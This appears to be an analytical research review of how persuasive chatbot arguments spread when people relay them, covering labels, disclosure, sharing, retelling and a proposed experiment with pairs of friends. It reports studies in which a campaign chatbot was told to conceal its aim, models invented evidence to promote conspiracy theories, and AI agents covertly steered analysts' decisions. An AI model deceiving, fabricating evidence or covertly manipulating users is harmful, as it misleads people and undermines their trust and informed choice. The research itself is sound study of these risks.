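Tailoring messages to the user explains little of the gap. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave models information about the person they were talking to, persuasion rose by only 0.43 points on average. A reply written for one user should therefore lose little of its persuasiveness just because someone else reads it.

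The amount of information probably matters more. In the 2026 experiments, the models normally wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly. When the researchers held them to about 55 words at a debater's typing speed, the models' effect fell by 4.2 points and they did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. A 200-word relayed message may therefore persuade less partly because it is short, not only because the AI can't reply to the reader. If so, pasting a whole conversation preserves more of its persuasive effect than pasting the last paragraph, as long as the recipient reads it.

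Other evidence suggests an even smaller loss. Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of persuasive AI and found that all of them changed attitudes. They found no sign that interaction or tailoring worked much better than a single generic message. But these experiments used texts written to persuade a stranger. A real relayed reply often answers a question that the second reader never sees, so two thirds may be too high an estimate for an ordinary pasted reply.

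A shared link may persuade more than pasted text because it shows someone else reacting to the argument. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants joined a conversation about eating habits with a second AI agent, and the arguments were aimed at both of them. Participants rated the persuasion as more effective when the agent was persuaded. When the agent resisted to the end, their own attitudes changed less than in the control condition. The same might be true when the other listener is a human user. If so, a transcript that ends with the user conceding would persuade more than the arguments alone, and one in which the user never concedes would persuade less.

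### Whose words the reader thinks they are

Naming a chatbot as the author of a written argument seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is, though people who hide a chatbot's role presumably expect it to count against the message. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it.

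The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average, and 92% of the people who saw a label believed it. Messages labeled as human moved support about one point more than those labeled as AI. That difference could easily be chance, and the data rule out one much larger than three points. Willingness to share the message didn't differ significantly either. Older participants, however, responded worse to the AI label than to the human one. Few people argue about the policies tested, such as drug importation, and the researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors by hand, so an AI label might weaken a cruder message on a more divisive subject more.

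Conversations give a similar result. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which talking with a model reduced participants' false beliefs whether they thought it was an AI or a person.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that labeling AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by between 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Labels likely affect images more than written arguments because a photograph is evidence that something happened and an AI-generated image is not, while an argument about drug prices can be right whoever wrote it.

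Readers respond more strongly to learning what a message is for than to learning that it came from an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a campaign's chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points with no notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. It moved a third group by only 6.3 points after they also saw its instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim. The label alone probably failed to reduce the effect because at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to a chatbot anyway.

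Relaying can remove the warning that a message is meant to persuade. If a campaign's chatbot has to disclose its purpose, the first reader sees the notice, but a friend who receives the pasted text sees only a message from someone they know. The text might then regain much of the persuasive force that the notice had removed. Nobody has tested this, and people are already on guard with a friend who is always sending political messages.

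Something similar applies to distrust of a particular chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced persuasion by 28%, and people who saw it argued back more. If someone passes on what ChatGPT said without naming ChatGPT, a reader with the same suspicion has no reason to apply it.

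Saying that a chatbot wrote the message can also help the sender. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to opposing political arguments, and more willing to share them, when they thought an AI had written them. Someone sending a conservative uncle a case for higher taxes might therefore do better to say that an AI wrote it.

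None of these experiments had a friend pass on the text, so they can't show how much a trusted sender adds. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study, where all the persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. They cite research on friends texting each other about the 2018 US midterm elections, which suggests that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective.

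### From persuaded to persuading

No published experiment appears to have had one reader pass a chatbot's argument to another and then measured the second reader's opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that the human persuaders could not borrow an AI's text. This was sensible for their purpose, but it meant that the experiments could not test how well a pasted reply persuades.

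The closest test is one of the experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In it, 1,272 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to one of four models. The model was told to argue either for or against the theory and was allowed to invent evidence. Before and after the conversation, each person wrote a mock social media post about the theory and rated how likely they would be to share it.

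The models that followed instructions were about equally good at raising and lowering belief, but they changed what people would share more when they argued against a theory. After a model argued against a theory, the proportion of people who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share a post opposing it rose by 22. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 each raised belief by more than 20 points when arguing for a theory, but the proportion willing to share a supporting post rose by less than nine points, which could be chance. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the theories, and people believed them less after talking to it.

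People were evidently more careful about what they would publish than about what they came to believe. Costello and colleagues suggest that participants may have been protecting their reputations, since people think less of those who share false claims. This supports the view that people who relay messages act as a check. But the participants were asked about public posts on conspiracy theories, and a private message to a sister is less risky. They also started out unsure, unlike the users who posted manifestos for Spiral Personas.

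A change of opinion doesn't show that someone will pass a message on, because relaying is an action, and an AI's effect on what people do may differ from its effect on what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues, citing that research, note that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations dense with information are less effective at getting people to act.

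People may also relay an AI's arguments without deciding to. OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями* reports an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for farmers. For each of four decisions, the researchers secretly set the analyst's AI agent to favour one of two defensible options, chosen by coin toss. Analysts switched from their initial choice 60% of the time when the agent opposed it and 6% of the time when the agent agreed.

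In their written justifications, 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments at least once, sometimes word for word, but only 15% said so. Anthropic had deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, so the influence is probably weaker in everyday use. Even so, people who read such a report are reading the agent's reasoning under the analyst's name.

### How an argument changes in retelling

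Most people who use a chatbot in a discussion don't paste its words. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into online groups of five to discuss pets, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. In the groups with a chat assistant, 94% of participants used it at least once, but only 13–16% of their comments overlapped directly with its text. They found one another's comments less informative than participants in groups without AI did. But a comment can persuade readers who find it uninformative, so this result doesn't show that the comments were less persuasive.

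Rewording probably drops some of the facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, with persuasion rising roughly with the logarithm of that number. Conversations with 12 claims were 4.2 points less persuasive than those with 37, a loss of about 2.6 points for each halving. If a fixed text moves its reader by seven points and every retelling keeps half of its claims, the next reader would move by about 4.4 points and the one after by 1.8. This is only a rough guide, because the shorter messages in that experiment were also slower, and a sender who knows the reader well may keep the half that matters.

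People may drop accurate claims and keep false ones when they pass a message on. In the same experiments, how strongly people felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the proportion of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). First readers may hesitate to post a conspiracy theory, but they can't be relied on to remove a wrong statistic about housing.

No comparable experiment seems to exist on people retelling a chatbot's argument several times. In the experiments on AI agents described earlier, the subject of a message often changed after a few retellings unless the message included an order to copy it exactly. People shorten and embellish for different reasons than AI agents do, so their versions may change in different ways.

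### An experiment with pairs of friends

Researchers could measure the second step by recruiting pairs of friends. They would randomly assign one member of each pair to a persuasive conversation with a model about a policy or to an unrelated chat. That person would then write to the friend about the policy. With the writer's permission, the researchers would randomly choose whether the friend received that message or the model's own text, and whether it carried the writer's name or a stranger's. Some friends would receive nothing. Everyone would rate the policy before the experiment, just after it and a month later.

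Comparing messages written after the two kinds of chat would show whether a persuaded person persuades others. Comparing the writer's message with the model's text would show what rewording does, and comparing the sender names would show what trust in the sender adds. The researchers could also count the claims in each version and note which ones the writer kept.

The spread of results in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment implies that ratings vary by about 20 points after allowing for people's starting opinions. An experiment would therefore need about 1,600 pairs in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between them. If it waited for people to relay something by choice and only one in ten did, the average effect across all pairs would shrink from two points to 0.2, and it would need 100 times as many pairs. It is better to have everyone send a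 message and ask separately whether they would have done so unprompted.

### A chain from first reader to second

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps: a person must first receive a message, then accept it. For a relayed message, the first step depends on whether someone passes it on.

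Suppose 1,000 people each have a conversation with an AI that moves them by 13 points. If 2% of them relay the argument as a fixed text to ten readers each, it reaches 200 readers and moves each by seven points. The total movement is 13,000 points among the people who had the conversations and 1,400 among the readers. The 13-point and seven-point effects are close to the experimental results, but the relaying figures are invented.

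| Change to the example | Total points, first readers | Total points, second readers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13,000 | 1,400 |
| The conversation is half as persuasive | 6,500 | 1,400 |
| The relayed text persuades as well as a GPT-4.5 conversation (10.5 points) | 13,000 | 2,100 |
| 0.1% of first readers relay it | 13,000 | 70 |
| 10% of first readers relay it | 13,000 | 7,000 |
| One of the 20 relayers has 10,000 readers | 13,000 | 71,330 |

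The chance of relaying matters more to the second readers' total than either persuasive effect because it varies more. Doubling either the chance of relaying or the second-reader effect would double that total. But the chance of relaying could plausibly differ a hundredfold between a dull reply and a striking one, while the second-reader effect probably varies by a factor of only a few. The number of readers can vary even more, as the last row shows. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that, in mass persuasion generally, exposure varies far more than the persuasiveness of each message.

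The second row assumes that people relay an argument equally often whether or not it convinced them. This oversimplifies, but the link between being convinced and sharing may be weak. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, changes in belief and changes in sharing correlated at only about 0.34 to 0.41.

Later retellings add few readers in the original example. If 2% of the 200 second readers also relay the argument, to ten people each, they reach 40 third readers, who in turn reach eight more, and all the later retellings together add only about 50 people. The chain would keep growing only if each reader passed the argument to more than one other person on average. At a 2% relay rate, each relayer would have to reach more than 50 people.
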